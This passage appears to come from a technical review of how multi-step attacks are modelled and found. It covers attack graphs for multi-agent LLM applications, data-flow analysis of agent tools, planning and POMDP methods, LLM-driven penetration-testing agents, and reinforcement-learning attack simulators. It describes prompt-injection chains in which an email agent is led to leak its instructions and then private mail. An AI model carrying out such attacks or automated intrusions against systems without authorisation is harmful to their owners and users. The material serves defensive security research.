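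This assumption will often be false for agents in the same application. If they all run on the same model, wording that deceives one is more likely to deceive the others. Success at one step can also make the next harder, for example if the text has become suspicious or garbled by the time it reaches the second agent. Without independence, the same three rates could give any overall probability between 0 and 0.5.

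Taking the highest score among alternatives understates the risk when an attacker can try more than one. If a second, independent route scored 0.15, ATAG would still report 0.24, but an attacker who could try both would succeed about 35% of the time (1 − 0.76 × 0.85). A goal with twenty mediocre routes could therefore rank below a goal with a single good one.

The formula also goes wrong when several conditions of a rule depend on the same earlier step. The second case study is an application that reads, sorts and answers email. The rule for the final data leak requires an injection at the coordinating agent, a misclassified message, and a leak of the application's instructions. The last two also depend on that injection. Multiplying everything together counts the injection four times, so if it worked 60% of the time, it would contribute a factor of about 0.13 (0.6⁴) to the score instead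 of 0.6. The formula will therefore make routes through highly connected applications look less likely than they are.

ATAG also scores each agent by multiplying the success rate of attacks on it by its number of links to other agents. The number of links is a proxy for the damage an attacker could do. By this measure, an agent that makes bank transfers and has one link would rank below an equally vulnerable agent that formats text and has five links.

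### Does the graph find attacks?

The case studies of ATAG show that its notation can represent multi-step attacks. The researchers devised an attack on each application, wrote rules to express its steps, and then ran the program, which returned the attack. Because the rules already described each attack, these results are little evidence that ATAG can discover attacks. Gandhi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that ATAG "successfully captured all demonstrated vulnerabilities and attack paths" and that this validates its ability to identify multi-step attacks. Xu and colleagues likewise describe it as automating the discovery of multi-step paths.

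In the email case, for example, the attacker sends a first message that causes the application to reveal its internal instructions, then uses them to write a second message that extracts private email. The leaked instructions help with the wording, but an attacker who guessed well could do without them. Yet the rule for the data leak lists them as a requirement, because one team carried out one attack in that order. A defender who trusted the graph might believe that keeping the instructions secret would protect the mailbox.

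A good reply to this objection is that people always supply the individual steps of an attack graph, and the graph is useful because it joins them in ways that nobody had considered. MulVAL's designers wrote 24 general rules that were not specific to any company's network. When Ou and colleagues ran the program on a real network with hundreds of users, it found a violation of the access policy, which the administrators then fixed. ATAG's rules have variables in place of agents, so they would also apply to another application with a similar layout. If a developer connected a new agent to the trip planner, the program could recompute the consequences in moments.

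This reply helps ATAG only to the extent that its rules are general, and they are much narrower than MulVAL's. A MulVAL rule refers to a class of flaw, such as any that lets a remote attacker gain privileges, so the existing rules already cover newly reported flaws of that class. ATAG's published rules name particular attack procedures from its database, so adding a record for a new procedure has no effect until someone also writes a rule that mentions it. ATAG can therefore recombine only attacks that someone has already thought of as parts of a chain.

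The case for using ATAG to rank repairs is stronger, because a defender needs only the known attacks to work out which change would block most of them. But the trip planner has only one attack route, so ranking repairs is not useful there, and the email application has only two harmful goals. Gandhi and colleagues leave larger applications to future work.

A proper test would resemble the one that Sommestad and Sandström gave MulVAL. Researchers would fix the rules in advance, apply them to agent applications that the rule writers had never seen, have independent testers attack those applications, and count the hits and misses. Nobody seems to have published such a test. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) addresses a related problem, the labour of writing facts and rules, by generating them automatically for MulVAL. Its purpose is to guide AI agents that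 carry out penetration tests, and it cites ATAG only as related work. It leaves the accuracy of the generated rules, the most doubtful part of the method, to a later study.

### Mapping which tools can pass data to which

Other researchers have built graphs of AI agents without using a catalogue of attacks. They work out where data could travel by examining an agent's tools or program code without running them, which is a form of static analysis. They typically look for routes from a source, such as a tool that reads files, to a sink, such as a tool that sends email.

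The most informative results come from Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, who drew the graph first and then ran the agent along every route in it. They were looking for accidental leaks. In their example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor the date and amount of a payment. The agent reads the whole transaction record and emails the credit card number and security code as well. They define the over-exposed data as

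D_OE = (D_trans \ (D_nec ∪ D_int)) ∩ D_total,

which is everything the agent retrieved (D_total) and passed on (D_trans), except what the recipient's tool needed (D_nec) or the user meant to send (D_int).

AgentRaft builds its graph in two stages. It first compares the types of data that tools accept and return, and keeps the pairs in which one tool's output could serve as another's input. Many of these pairs make no sense, so a language model then reads the tools' descriptions and discards the pairs with no plausible connection. Across four test agents with a total of 121 functions, AgentRaft reported 312 connections, of which 301 were correct. It missed 20, mostly dependencies that were absent from the tools' descriptions.

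The program then lists every non-looping route from a source to a sink and writes five user requests for each route. The requests ask for specific items and lead the agent through the tools in order. The agent followed the intended order 94% of the time. A panel of three language models judges whether the agent sent anything beyond what was necessary or intended.

In testing, 347 of the 608 routes in the graph (57%) exposed too much data, and the other 261 produced no violation. A possible flow of data is therefore a reason to run a test, but counting such flows would greatly overstate how often an agent leaks.

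The graph made the search more efficient. Random search struggled to find more than 20% of the violations in 300 attempts, while AgentRaft found 69% within 50 requests and about 99% within 150. These must be shares of the violations that testing had already revealed, since the total number is unknown. Even so, ATAG lacks this kind of evidence. Lin and colleagues used AgentRaft's graph to find routes that leaked, without knowing in advance which ones would.

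The result has limits. The researchers built the four agents themselves, although with tools modelled on real ones, and labelled the sources and sinks by hand. Every request came from a simulated honest user, not an attacker. Many of these failures are also not compositional, because checking the outgoing email alone could have caught the card number.

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied deliberate attacks in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, a much larger study. They examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 public MCP servers for the three abilities in Willison's "lethal trifecta": taking in outside content, reading private data, and sending data out. They found 1,062 tools (8.7%), spread over 370 servers (27.2%), that could be part of an attack chain combining these abilities. The tools are legitimate, and a user who connects several servers may give an agent all three abilities without noticing.

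This census counts the parts of an attack chain separately, so it does not show how many users have tools that form a complete chain. An agent with three tools of the first kind, four of the second and two of the third has 24 possible chains (3 × 4 × 2), while an agent with fifty file readers and no way to send data out has none. Reviewing servers one at a time cannot distinguish these cases, so a useful graph has to describe the tools in a particular agent's session.

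For a developer's own application, the program code should provide that description, but it is often hard to read. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) notes that agent frameworks can hide the connections between tools behind wrappers, plug-ins, functions registered only at runtime, and tools on remote MCP servers. Several analyses use a language model to fill such gaps. For example, the analysis in *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026) maps an application's agents and tools, marks every tool that sends data outside, has a model label sensitive data, and gives the developer a ranked list of risks before release.

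Researchers have also begun to look for failures other than leaks. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) searches an agent's code for feedback loops that could repeat a costly or irreversible action without an effective limit. AgentRaft's list of routes leaves out loops, so it would not contain this failure.

An influence is hardest to map when no data moves from source to sink. For example, an agent may read a web page and then delete a file because of what the page said, even though the delete command contains no text from the page. Security researchers call this implicit control flow. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which tracks how information spreads through agents, includes 40 test scenarios of this type. A graph of compatible inputs and outputs would not connect the page to the deletion, because the only link between them is the model's decision.

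## Planning attacks from preconditions and effects

A tester who wants one attack to try against a system can use a planner instead of graphing every possible attack. The planner searches for a single sequence of steps that reaches a chosen goal, and explores only as much of the system as that search requires. AI researchers have applied planning to computer security since about 2005, and a commercial penetration-testing tool has used it since 2010. The results depend on a written model of what each attack step requires and changes, and this model has proved much harder to get right than the search.

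### Classical planning

In classical planning, the tester writes down the starting state, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of each action. The method assumes that the tester knows the starting state completely and that every action always has its stated effects.

Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)*, use a small network as their example. It has a web server in an outer zone, a workstation in a user zone and a database in a sensitive zone, and each of these machines has a known flaw. The attacker starts from a machine on the internet, which connects only to the outer zone, and wants the contents of the database. In a simplified version of their notation, the first step of an attack is

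controls(internet) ∧ connects(internet, web) ∧ flawed(web) → controls(web).

The facts left of the arrow are the preconditions, joined by "and" (∧), and the fact on the right is the effect. At the start, the attacker can reach only one flawed machine, the web server. Taking it over makes "controls(web)" true, which is a precondition for attacking the machines behind it. If the firewall lets the web server contact the database, the planner can return a plan with two break-ins. Otherwise, the planner can look for a longer route through the workstation.

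An effect can also make a fact false. In the same example, a failed exploit may crash the web server, making it unavailable to attack. Planning can therefore represent the loss of the patent application, which a graph that only adds facts cannot. Suppose that in the model, the agent will delete the original only if an archived copy exists, and deleting all ZIP files removes that copy. A planner would then have to put the three requests in the harmful order, because no other order destroys the document.

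Testers usually write these descriptions in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file, the domain, contains action templates with placeholders for the machines. A second file, the problem, lists the actual machines, the starting facts and the goal. Any planner that reads PDDL can attempt the problem, so a security team can use one that someone else built for another purpose.

A model of this kind also lets a defender test repairs before paying for them. Speicher and colleagues run the simulated attacker against versions of the network with different sets of repairs, and look for the affordable set that leaves the attacker with the lowest chance of success.

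### What a planner guarantees

A complete planner will find a plan if the model contains one, given enough time and memory. Each step of the plan will be valid according to the model. If the planner exhausts the search without finding a plan, the model contains none.

These guarantees do not extend to the real system. Hoffmann (2015), in *Simulated Penetration Testing*, warns that finding no attack in a model of a network does not prove that the network is safe. That would require a model that either matched the network exactly or erred only by including attacks that would fail on the real network. Modern networks are too large and change too quickly for testers to build either kind of model.

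If the planner's model omits a precondition, the planner may return an attack that does not work, which the tester can discover by running the plan. If the model omits an action or a fact, the planner may miss an attack that would work, and a search that finds nothing does not show what is missing. For example, a complete planner working from MulVAL's facts and assumptions would have missed the same break-ins that MulVAL missed in its test against human attackers.

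### From the network to the single machine

*Attack Planning in the Real World* (Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte, 2013; first presented in 2010) connected planners to Core Impact, a commercial penetration-testing tool. The software translates the tool's library of exploits and its information about the network into PDDL. An off-the-shelf planner returns a plan, and the tool carries it out. The library had about 700 exploits, nearly 300 of which worked remotely. Each remote exploit needed a separate action for every operating system it could attack, so the model had up to 1,800 actions.

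One of the planners, Metric-FF, avoids building the whole state graph by first exploring the states it estimates are closest to the goal. It estimates this distance by solving an easier version of the problem in which facts never become false. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues point out that monotonic attack graphs make the same assumption. Metric-FF uses the assumption only to guide its search, so the final plan can still account for facts that become false.

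The software planned an attack on a simulated network of 480 machines in 25 seconds. When the attacker had to break through twenty machines one after another, the plan grew to more than sixty steps, but planning took no more memory. MulVAL had handled 1,000 machines a few years earlier, so the more important advance was that the software could execute its plan and show whether it worked.

These speeds are also little evidence that planners can handle long attacks whose steps interfere with each other. Hoffmann, who developed Metric-FF and advised the company, shows that the published model is very simple once the planner has the full network description. Each exploit takes the attacker from one machine to a neighbouring one, and the attacker never loses anything already gained. With a single target machine, finding the best plan is the same as finding the shortest path through the network,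 which is much easier than planning in general. The company still had good reasons to use a planner, because it saved development time and the model could later include more complicated actions.

The assumption of complete knowledge was a bigger practical problem. Core Impact ran extensive scans before planning and then gave the planner the most plausible configuration of each machine. Other work often avoided real networks. *Automated Penetration Testing* (Skandylas and Asplund, 2024) compares six groups of earlier studies, most of them using planning or reinforcement learning, and lists five as tested only in simulation. It also finds that most methods needed some prior information about the target.

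*ChainReactor* (De Pasquale, Grishchenko and colleagues, 2024) applies planning to a setting where complete knowledge is a more realistic assumption. The attacker already has limited access to one machine and wants full control of it (privilege escalation). The tool reads the machine's programs, settings and known flaws, translates them into PDDL, and uses a planner to search for a chain of actions leading to full control. Some actions exploit a flaw and others are ordinary operations, so the tool can find compositional vulnerabilities.

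De Pasquale and colleagues ran the tool on three deliberately vulnerable machines and on 681 real cloud machines, 504 from Amazon and 177 from Digital Ocean. It rediscovered the known chains on the test machines and found previously unreported ones on 20 of the cloud machines, or about 3%. This is much better evidence of discovery than ATAG's case studies provide, because nobody had written the new chains into the model. On the other 97%, the tool reported no new chain using the actions its designers had described, which doesn't show that those machines are safe.

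### Planning with incomplete knowledge

An outside attacker starts without a full description of the network. In *Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?*, Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2013) object that classical planning ignores the incomplete knowledge that characterises hacking. They instead use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which models a sequence of actions taken when the true state is hidden.

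In a POMDP, the attacker keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state that the network might be in. Each action may change the state and produces an observation, such as "the scan found this program" or "the exploit failed". After taking action *a* and observing *o*, the attacker calculates the new belief *b*′ from the old belief *b*:

*b*′(*s*′) ∝ *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) × Σₛ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *b*(*s*).

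Here *T* is the probability that the action turns state *s* into state *s*′, and *O* is the probability of the observation if the new state is *s*′. The sign ∝ means the attacker rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the researchers' model of hacking, a machine's configuration fully determines what each scan or exploit will do. After a scan, the attacker therefore updates its belief by ruling out every configuration that the observation contradicts and rescaling the probabilities of the rest.

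*POMDPs Make Better Hackers*, a 2012 paper by the same three researchers, shows why this matters with a worked example. An attacker has two exploits for one machine. They target different programs, but the same memory protection blocks both. The last test was 30 days ago, and the attacker believes with more than 70% probability that someone has since turned the protection on. A successful break-in earns 100 points, and every scan or exploit subtracts 10.

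Suppose a scan shows that the first program is present. The second exploit now has about a 20% chance of working, so its expected value is 100 × 0.2 − 10 = 10 points. The attacker tries the first exploit instead, and it fails. The failure makes it more likely that the protection is on, which lowers the second exploit's chance of working to about 5%. Its expected value is now 100 × 0.05 − 10 = −5 points, so the attacker should give up on this machine.

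Classical planning assumes that every step works, so a classical plan includes no such change of course. ATAG's risk score also would not reflect the connection between the two exploits.

The POMDP also treats scanning as an action that carries a penalty. Before classical planning begins, the tester has to run every scan that might be relevant, which takes time and creates network traffic. A POMDP attacker scans for a program only if the result could affect the next decision.

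### Why exact solutions break down

The number of hidden states grows exponentially with the number of machines. In the example above, a single machine is either under the attacker's control or in one of 18 configurations, so it has 19 possible states. Two machines have 361 combined states (19²), and ten have about six trillion (19¹⁰). The belief must assign a probability to each combined state, and a policy must specify an action for every belief that might arise. Real machines have far more than 18 configurations.

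Sarraute and colleagues dealt with this by solving a separate POMDP for each machine and combining the results according to the structure of the network. With around 100 machines and 100 exploits, this took less than 37 seconds. They could check attack quality only on networks small enough to solve as a whole, which had at most six machines. On those networks, attack quality was 2% lower on average than when solving the whole network, and 14% lower at worst. The average loss rose with the number of machines, reaching 4.4% at six, so we cannot infer the loss at 100 machines from the small overall average.

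Realistic probabilities are also hard to find, and faster computers will not solve that problem. Sarraute and colleagues derived the starting belief from a simple model of how often people update their software, and they name this as the main weakness of their test. Three years later, Hoffmann called the question of how to obtain a starting belief "still wide open". If the belief is wrong, the policy will be optimal for a network that differs from the real one, and the attacker may skip a promising exploit or waste effort on a hopeless one.

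Researchers have therefore tried models that need less information. *Partially Observable Contingent Planning for Penetration Testing* (Shmaryahu, Shani and colleagues, 2017) proposes contingent planning, which tracks what might be true without assigning probabilities and prepares a branch of the plan for each possible observation. Hoffmann suggests a Markov decision process (MDP), which drops the hidden configurations and gives each exploit a success probability, a statistic that security companies already collect. In the version that Speicher and colleagues use, an exploit might succeed with probability 0.5, do nothing with probability 0.49, and crash the machine with probability 0.01.

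In an MDP, each attempt at an exploit succeeds or fails independently of earlier attempts, so an exploit with a 30% success rate would have a 97% chance of working at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.7¹⁰). On a real network, an exploit that fails because the machine has the wrong configuration will usually fail again. Hoffmann therefore allows the attacker to use each exploit only once on each machine.

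Neither assumption fits AI agents well. Forbidding a second try would understate the risk, and CAISI's repeated attacks showed that tries are not independent. A realistic model would need both chance and a hidden state. The hidden state would have to describe how a language model will react to a piece of text, which no scanner can measure.

### CheckMate

Classical planners need someone to describe every action and outcome in advance. Language models can interpret messy output but tend to lose track of long tasks. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in a system called CheckMate.

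CheckMate starts with the known facts about the target, which may be only a network address. The planner finds which of its predefined actions are reachable from the current facts and lists the possible next steps. A language model picks one, and an agent carries it out. Many actions have effects marked as unknown, because nobody can predict what a scan will find. For these, a language model or a fixed set of rules translates the output into new facts for the planner. The cycle repeats until CheckMate reaches the goal or has no actions left.

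This removes the need to know the whole network beforehand or to have a table of probabilities, but the plan now depends on the language model reading the results correctly. If the model records a flaw that does not exist, the planner will apply its rules correctly to a false fact. The published procedure only adds facts to the state, so it has no obvious way to retract one. Wang and colleagues give no error rate for the translation step.

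They tested the system on 120 randomly chosen targets from Vulhub, a public collection of software packages with known flaws, each running in its own isolated container. They removed the names so that a model could not recognise the targets. Human reviewers compared each run with the known solution and recorded which of eleven milestones it had reached. The first is listing the machines and services, the seventh is gaining an interactive session with an ordinary user's rights, and the ninth is gaining one with full control. The last two are moving to another machine and obtaining credentials or private data.

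CheckMate reached the seventh milestone in 88% of its attempts. The strongest competing system was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the Sonnet 4.5 model. Wang and colleagues report an improvement in success rates of "over 20%" but do not say whether this is in percentage points or relative. If the figure refers to the seventh milestone, Claude Code's rate would be below 68% if the improvement is in percentage points, or below about 73% if it is relative.

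The comparison of time and cost covers 20 tasks that both systems could complete. CheckMate averaged $0.68 and just under eight minutes per task, which was 53% cheaper and 54% faster than Claude Code. In one task, CheckMate needed three steps and Claude Code needed 26. Claude Code gave up on two standard scans because of a permission problem it could have fixed, and later switched back and forth between unfinished attempts.

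It is less clear how much of the higher success rate comes from planning. CheckMate also had a large library of ready-made actions for specialised tools, whereas Claude Code tended to write its own scripts instead of using such tools. To separate the effect of planning from that of the tools, Wang and colleagues gave Claude Code a searchable database of more than 14,000 of them, and in another version had it keep a structured plan in a file. CheckMate was still cheaper and faster than either version. But the comparison used only 20 tasks, and every system solved each task at least once in three tries. It therefore shows that CheckMate was more efficient and consistent, but not that it can break into targets the others can't.

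The targets also require little long-range planning. Each simulates a flaw in a single application, and Wang and colleagues note that many may offer no way to reach the later milestones, such as moving to another machine. CheckMate's results are good evidence that a planner can keep an agent organised during a short attack, but they don't show whether it can do so during the long chains of steps across many machines that first made planning attractive.

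### Who writes the actions?

CheckMate can only try actions that somebody has described, and the software industry constantly discloses new flaws. Language models may be able to write these descriptions. *Hybrid Privilege Escalation and Remote Code Execution Exploit Chains* (2025) presents ALFA-Chains, which uses a language model to classify known exploits and describe them in PDDL. Ordinary planners then combine these exploits into chains that can cross large networks. The chains mix exploits that break into a machine with exploits that gain more control over it.

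In *CVE2AP*, Cui, Scotti and Mirandola (2026) try to work out an attack from a short public notice about a flaw, which is harder than classifying an existing exploit. Their program gives a language model the notice, asks for a complete PDDL description of an attack, from the exposed system to the final damage, and runs a planner on the result. If the planner reports a syntax error or finds no plan, the program returns the error message to the model, which gets up to three chances to correct the description.

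Cui and colleagues tested this on 21 flaws for which experts had already written reference models. They used twelve combinations of settings, with and without features such as worked examples and error messages. GPT-5.5 from OpenAI did best:

| Test of the generated description | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rules of PDDL | 86.9% | 13.1% |
| Contains a plan | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| Describes the attack correctly, according to a language model | 93.1% | 6.9% |
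| Describes the attack correctly, according to a measure of text similarity | 53.8% | 46.2% |

The last two rows are supposed to measure the same thing but differ by almost 40 percentage points. Text similarity could be too strict, because a correct description may use different words from the reference. The language model may be too lenient. The share of descriptions it approved is larger than the share that were valid PDDL, so if both rates cover all the descriptions, it must have accepted some that a planner could not parse. Without checks by human experts, the true rate of correct descriptions remains uncertain.

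Smaller models did much worse. The largest model that Cui and colleagues ran on their own hardware had 32 billion parameters. It wrote valid PDDL 39.7% of the time, and only about a third of its descriptions contained a plan.

The planner's error messages improved validity by up to 49 percentage points and the share of descriptions with a plan by up to 41, depending on the model. They improved the language model's verdict on correctness by at most 12 points and slightly lowered text similarity. This is to be expected, since a planner can detect that a description is broken but not that it is false. A language model given the message "no plan found" might fix a genuine mistake, or it might delete a true precondition that prevented a plan. Insisting that an attack exists is reasonable for a known flaw. But in a test of an unfamiliar system, "no plan" may be the right answer, and a program that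 keeps revising the description until a plan appears would produce false alarms.

So far, CVE2AP handles only one flaw at a time, and errors would accumulate in a larger model. Even at the favourable rate of 93.1%, the chance that all ten descriptions in a ten-flaw network model are correct would be only about 49% (0.931¹⁰), assuming independent errors. One wrong description can be enough to make the model miss a real attack route or include a false one.

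### Do capable agents still need a planner?

A language model that plans well unaided would make much of this machinery unnecessary, and tests by Wang and colleagues give this objection some support. Before building CheckMate, they compared four specialised penetration-testing systems with three general coding agents. Claude Code, with no special preparation, beat all the specialised systems at almost every milestone. The best specialised system, which searches the internet for published exploits, never got past the fourth milestone, obtaining a usable exploit.

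The other two general agents, from OpenAI and Google, got little further than scanning. Wang and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.5 in different agent software and Claude Code with a smaller OpenAI model, but neither combination confirmed any exploitable weaknesses. Success required both a strong model and software that let the model notice a stalled command, stop it and try something else.

Sonnet 4.5 is now more than a year old, and Anthropic has replaced it several times. Wang and colleagues saw Claude Code repeat work, abandon half-finished attempts and overlook clues that an experienced tester would recognise. Better models are likely to make these mistakes less often, so CheckMate's lead from 2025 may have shrunk or vanished. To find out, someone would have to run a current agent with and without the planner, at equal cost, on networks where the attacker must cross several machines.

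A tester may still want a planner even if the agent is the better attacker, because an attacker needs only one route, while a tester also wants to know which routes remain after a repair. When CheckMate runs out of actions, it has a record of the steps it considered and the facts that ruled out the others. An agent that stops may have tried every possibility or abandoned a promising one.

Consistency matters for the same reason. Claude Code failed at least one of three identical runs on a quarter of the tasks, while CheckMate succeeded every time. If an inconsistent agent breaks in before a repair and fails afterwards, the repair may have worked or the agent may have failed by chance, and the tester would need many more runs to tell which.

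## Reinforcement learning for penetration testing of networks

A planner works from a written model of the attack steps, whereas reinforcement learning trains an attacker's policy by trial and error. Attackers trained this way can break into simulated networks of a few dozen machines. But a policy that works well on its training network often fails on another, sometimes even when only the machines' addresses have changed.

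### Episodes and rewards

*Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (Schwartz, 2018) treats an attack as a series of steps. Before each step, the attacker observes what it has found out about every machine: whether it controls the machine, whether it can reach it, and whether each service is present, absent or still unknown. The attacker then scans a machine or tries an exploit on one. An episode is one complete attempt and ends when the attacker controls every valuable machine or has taken 500 steps.

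The reward for a step is the value of any machine the attacker has just taken over, minus the cost of the action. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected discounted reward:

*J*(π) = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …].

Here *r*₀ is the reward for the first step, *r*₁ for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E stands for the average over many episodes, which differ because exploits can fail by chance.

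In Schwartz's experiments, every scan or exploit cost 1, a valuable machine was worth 10, and γ was 0.99. Each main test network had two valuable machines, and the attacker had to break into at least three machines to control both. Suppose an attacker scans each machine before attacking it and every exploit works:

| Step | Action | Reward | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Scan machine A | −1 | −1.00 |
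| 1 | Exploit machine A | −1 | −0.99 |
| 2 | Scan machine B | −1 | −0.98 |
| 3 | Exploit machine B (valuable) | 10 − 1 = 9 | 8.73 |
| 4 | Scan machine C | −1 | −0.96 |
| 5 | Exploit machine C (valuable) | 10 − 1 = 9 | 8.56 |
| | Total | 14 | 13.36 |

If the first exploit fails once and the attacker repeats it, each remaining reward arrives one step later and the discounted total falls to 12.23. An attacker that already knew which exploits would work could skip the scans and get a total of 16.73.

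### How a policy improves

One of the simplest learning methods is Q-learning. The attacker keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total discounted reward it can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s*. After each step, it corrects the estimate:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

The term *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the new state *s*′. The attacker moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way towards this value. Schwartz set α to 0.1. If all estimates start at zero, the first successful exploit of machine C raises the estimate for that exploit from 0 to 0.9. The preceding scan gets no credit until a later episode, and earlier actions get credit later still. The final reward therefore takes many episodes to influence the first step of a long attack.

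The attacker also has to find a successful attack by chance before it can learn from one. Two of Schwartz's three methods start by choosing every action at random, then gradually reduce the share of random actions to 5% and otherwise choose the action that looks best.

A table of estimates soon becomes too large. With 16 machines and five services, there are 3⁸⁰, or about 10³⁸, combinations of what the attacker might know about the services. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can give estimates for states that did not appear in training. Other methods adjust the policy directly. The most common in penetration testing is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and limits how much the policy can change in each update.

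Training an agent on real machines would be slow. Schwartz's simulator ran at least 17,000 actions per second, while a scan between two virtual machines took a quarter of a second and an exploit took three to five seconds.

Schwartz argues that reinforcement learning suits penetration testing because it needs no model of what each exploit does, and such models are hard to keep up to date. Although the learning method itself needs no such model, whoever builds the simulator has to decide which services each exploit works on and how often it succeeds, which is much the same information that a planner needs. Training on real machines is the only way to avoid this work.

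### Four simulators

Schwartz's Network Attack Simulator, which he and Hanna Kurniawati released more widely in 2019 as NASim, gave researchers a fast, free way to train attackers. In the main tests, the attacker could choose from 96 actions (one scan and five exploits for each of 16 machines) and knew the network's layout from the start. After two minutes of training on a laptop, attackers using three different learning methods solved 90% to 100% of test runs on three networks.

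An attacker that chose actions at random solved 40%, 53% and 97% of runs on the same networks, so on the easiest one it did better than one of the trained attackers. The trained attackers were far more efficient. The best random run on that network scored −49 points before discounting, which means it took 69 actions, while the best trained runs scored 17 and so took three. Three actions are too few to include a scan, so those attackers had memorised which exploits worked on that network.

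The performance of two of the three methods fell quickly on networks with more than 18 machines. The third maintained its performance up to 33 machines but did worse than random at 43. Every attacker trained for two minutes, so longer training would probably have helped.

Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) introduced CyberBattleSim, a simulation in which an attacker starts with control of one machine and tries to spread to others. The attacker can attack the machine it is on, attack another machine remotely, or connect to another machine. CyberBattleSim added stolen credentials and a simple defender that detects infected machines and reinstalls their software. In one example network, the shortest complete attack took about 20 actions, a person needed about 50 on a first try, and random choices took about 500. In a separate benchmark, some learning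 methods reached human level with practice, while others still performed poorly after 50 episodes. Microsoft called the simulation simplistic and said the large number of possible actions was a particular challenge.

*NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023) pairs a simulator with an emulator, a network of virtual machines running real operating systems and services. An attacker can train in the fast simulator and then run in the emulator, where software translates its actions into commands for a standard penetration-testing tool. In the one run the paper describes, the attacker reached a machine with sensitive data within 17 steps, on an emulated network of ten machines that included the router and the attacker's own machine.

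Some actions failed in the emulator for no obvious reason, and the attacker recovered by repeating them. It had no memory, and a failed action left its observations unchanged, so it usually made the same choice again. This worked because the failures were temporary, but the attacker could get stuck if an exploit never worked on a machine. The simulator did not include this case, because it was built on the assumption that an exploit works wherever the matching service is running. The attacker had also trained on the same type of network as the emulated one, so the run is evidence that the simulator was realistic enough for this small case, but not that the attacker could handle an unfamiliar network.

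*NASimJax* (Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds NASim to run on graphics processors, which makes it up to 80 times faster. It keeps generating different networks, all of them solvable. The attacker sees only the result of its latest action and has to rely on its record of past results, which makes the task a POMDP. It loses 1 point for each scan and 3 for each exploit, to discourage it from trying exploits blindly. It gains 1 point for each machine it discovers and 50 for each sensitive machine it fully controls.

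After a billion training steps on networks of 40 machines, PPO solved about 15% of the networks, and PQN, a form of Q-learning designed for graphics processors, solved about 37%. Simon and colleagues write that neither algorithm learned a meaningful policy.

| Simulator | Machines | Actions | Best result | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's simulator | 16 in the main tests | 96 | 100% of runs solved | Steep decline on larger networks |
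| CyberBattleSim | Small example networks | Three kinds | Human-level efficiency | Highly simplified network |
| NASimEmu | 10 emulated | Scans, exploits and privilege escalation on each machine | Sensitive data reached within 17 steps | A standard policy transferred poorly |
| NASimJax | 16, 26 and 40 | 256, 416 and 640 | About 37% at 40 machines in the first tests | Low success on large networks |

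### Why policies fail on new networks

A company hires a penetration tester to test a network that the tester has never seen. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) reports that researchers in this field still usually train and test a policy on exactly the same problem. An attacker can do well on this easier test by memorising a sequence of actions, as Schwartz's best runs show.

Some earlier small-scale studies tested attackers on unfamiliar cases. Becker, Reti and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing*, built three scenarios with two to four target machines each and made 72 variations of them. They trained more than 4,000 attackers to find good settings for three algorithms. Deep Q-learning failed at every stage, while A3C solved every scenario, including variations it had not trained on, and needed fewer actions on average than a hand-written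 decision tree.

*Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of memorisation. The attackers trained on five versions of a simulated company network of 11 machines and were tested on a sixth. Only the addresses differed between versions. Because the routes, flaws and goal were the same, an attacker that had learned the general strategy should have done just as well on the sixth. Attackers whose inputs depended on particular addresses did much worse.

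The simplest remedy is to hide the addresses. One attacker used Q-learning but replaced each address with a description, such as "a machine with port 22 open". This attacker transferred to the unseen version much better than the attackers that relied on addresses. NASimEmu instead shuffles the machines' identifiers at the start of each episode.

The design of the neural network can cause the same kind of failure. Janisch and colleagues compared two designs. The standard one has a separate set of inputs for each of up to 30 machines, so what it learns about the machine in position 3 doesn't help when a similar machine appears in position 8. The other applies the same calculation to every machine and can handle any number of them. The two did about equally well on the kinds of computer network they trained on. The second did better on computer networks with a different layout and size, even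 though it had 4,684 parameters and the standard one had 77,294.

### Varied training and GAP

Another approach is to vary the training so much that the attacker cannot succeed by memorising. Domain randomisation randomly changes details that should not matter to the attack, so the attacker has to learn a policy that works despite the changes. Meta-learning trains the attacker on many related tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly.

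*Mind the Gap* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which is unrelated to the 2026 paper with almost the same title, presents GAP, a system that combines real and simulated environments. The attacker first learns to break into a real virtual machine, and GAP saves the scan results as a simulated copy. A language model then writes new versions of these results that keep the same flaw but change other details, such as the port, operating system or software version.

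GAP uses these versions for meta-learning. Let φ be the numbers that define the policy and *Jᵢ* the expected reward on version *i*. The program makes a copy of the policy for each version and lets it practise:

φ′*ᵢ* = φ + α∇*Jᵢ*(φ).

The gradient ∇*Jᵢ* is the direction of change that raises the reward fastest. The program then changes the original policy so that the copies do better after their practice:

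φ ← φ + β∇Σ*ᵢ* *Jᵢ*(φ′*ᵢ*).

Here α and β set the size of each change. The resulting policy is a good starting point for all the versions, though it may not be the best for any single one.

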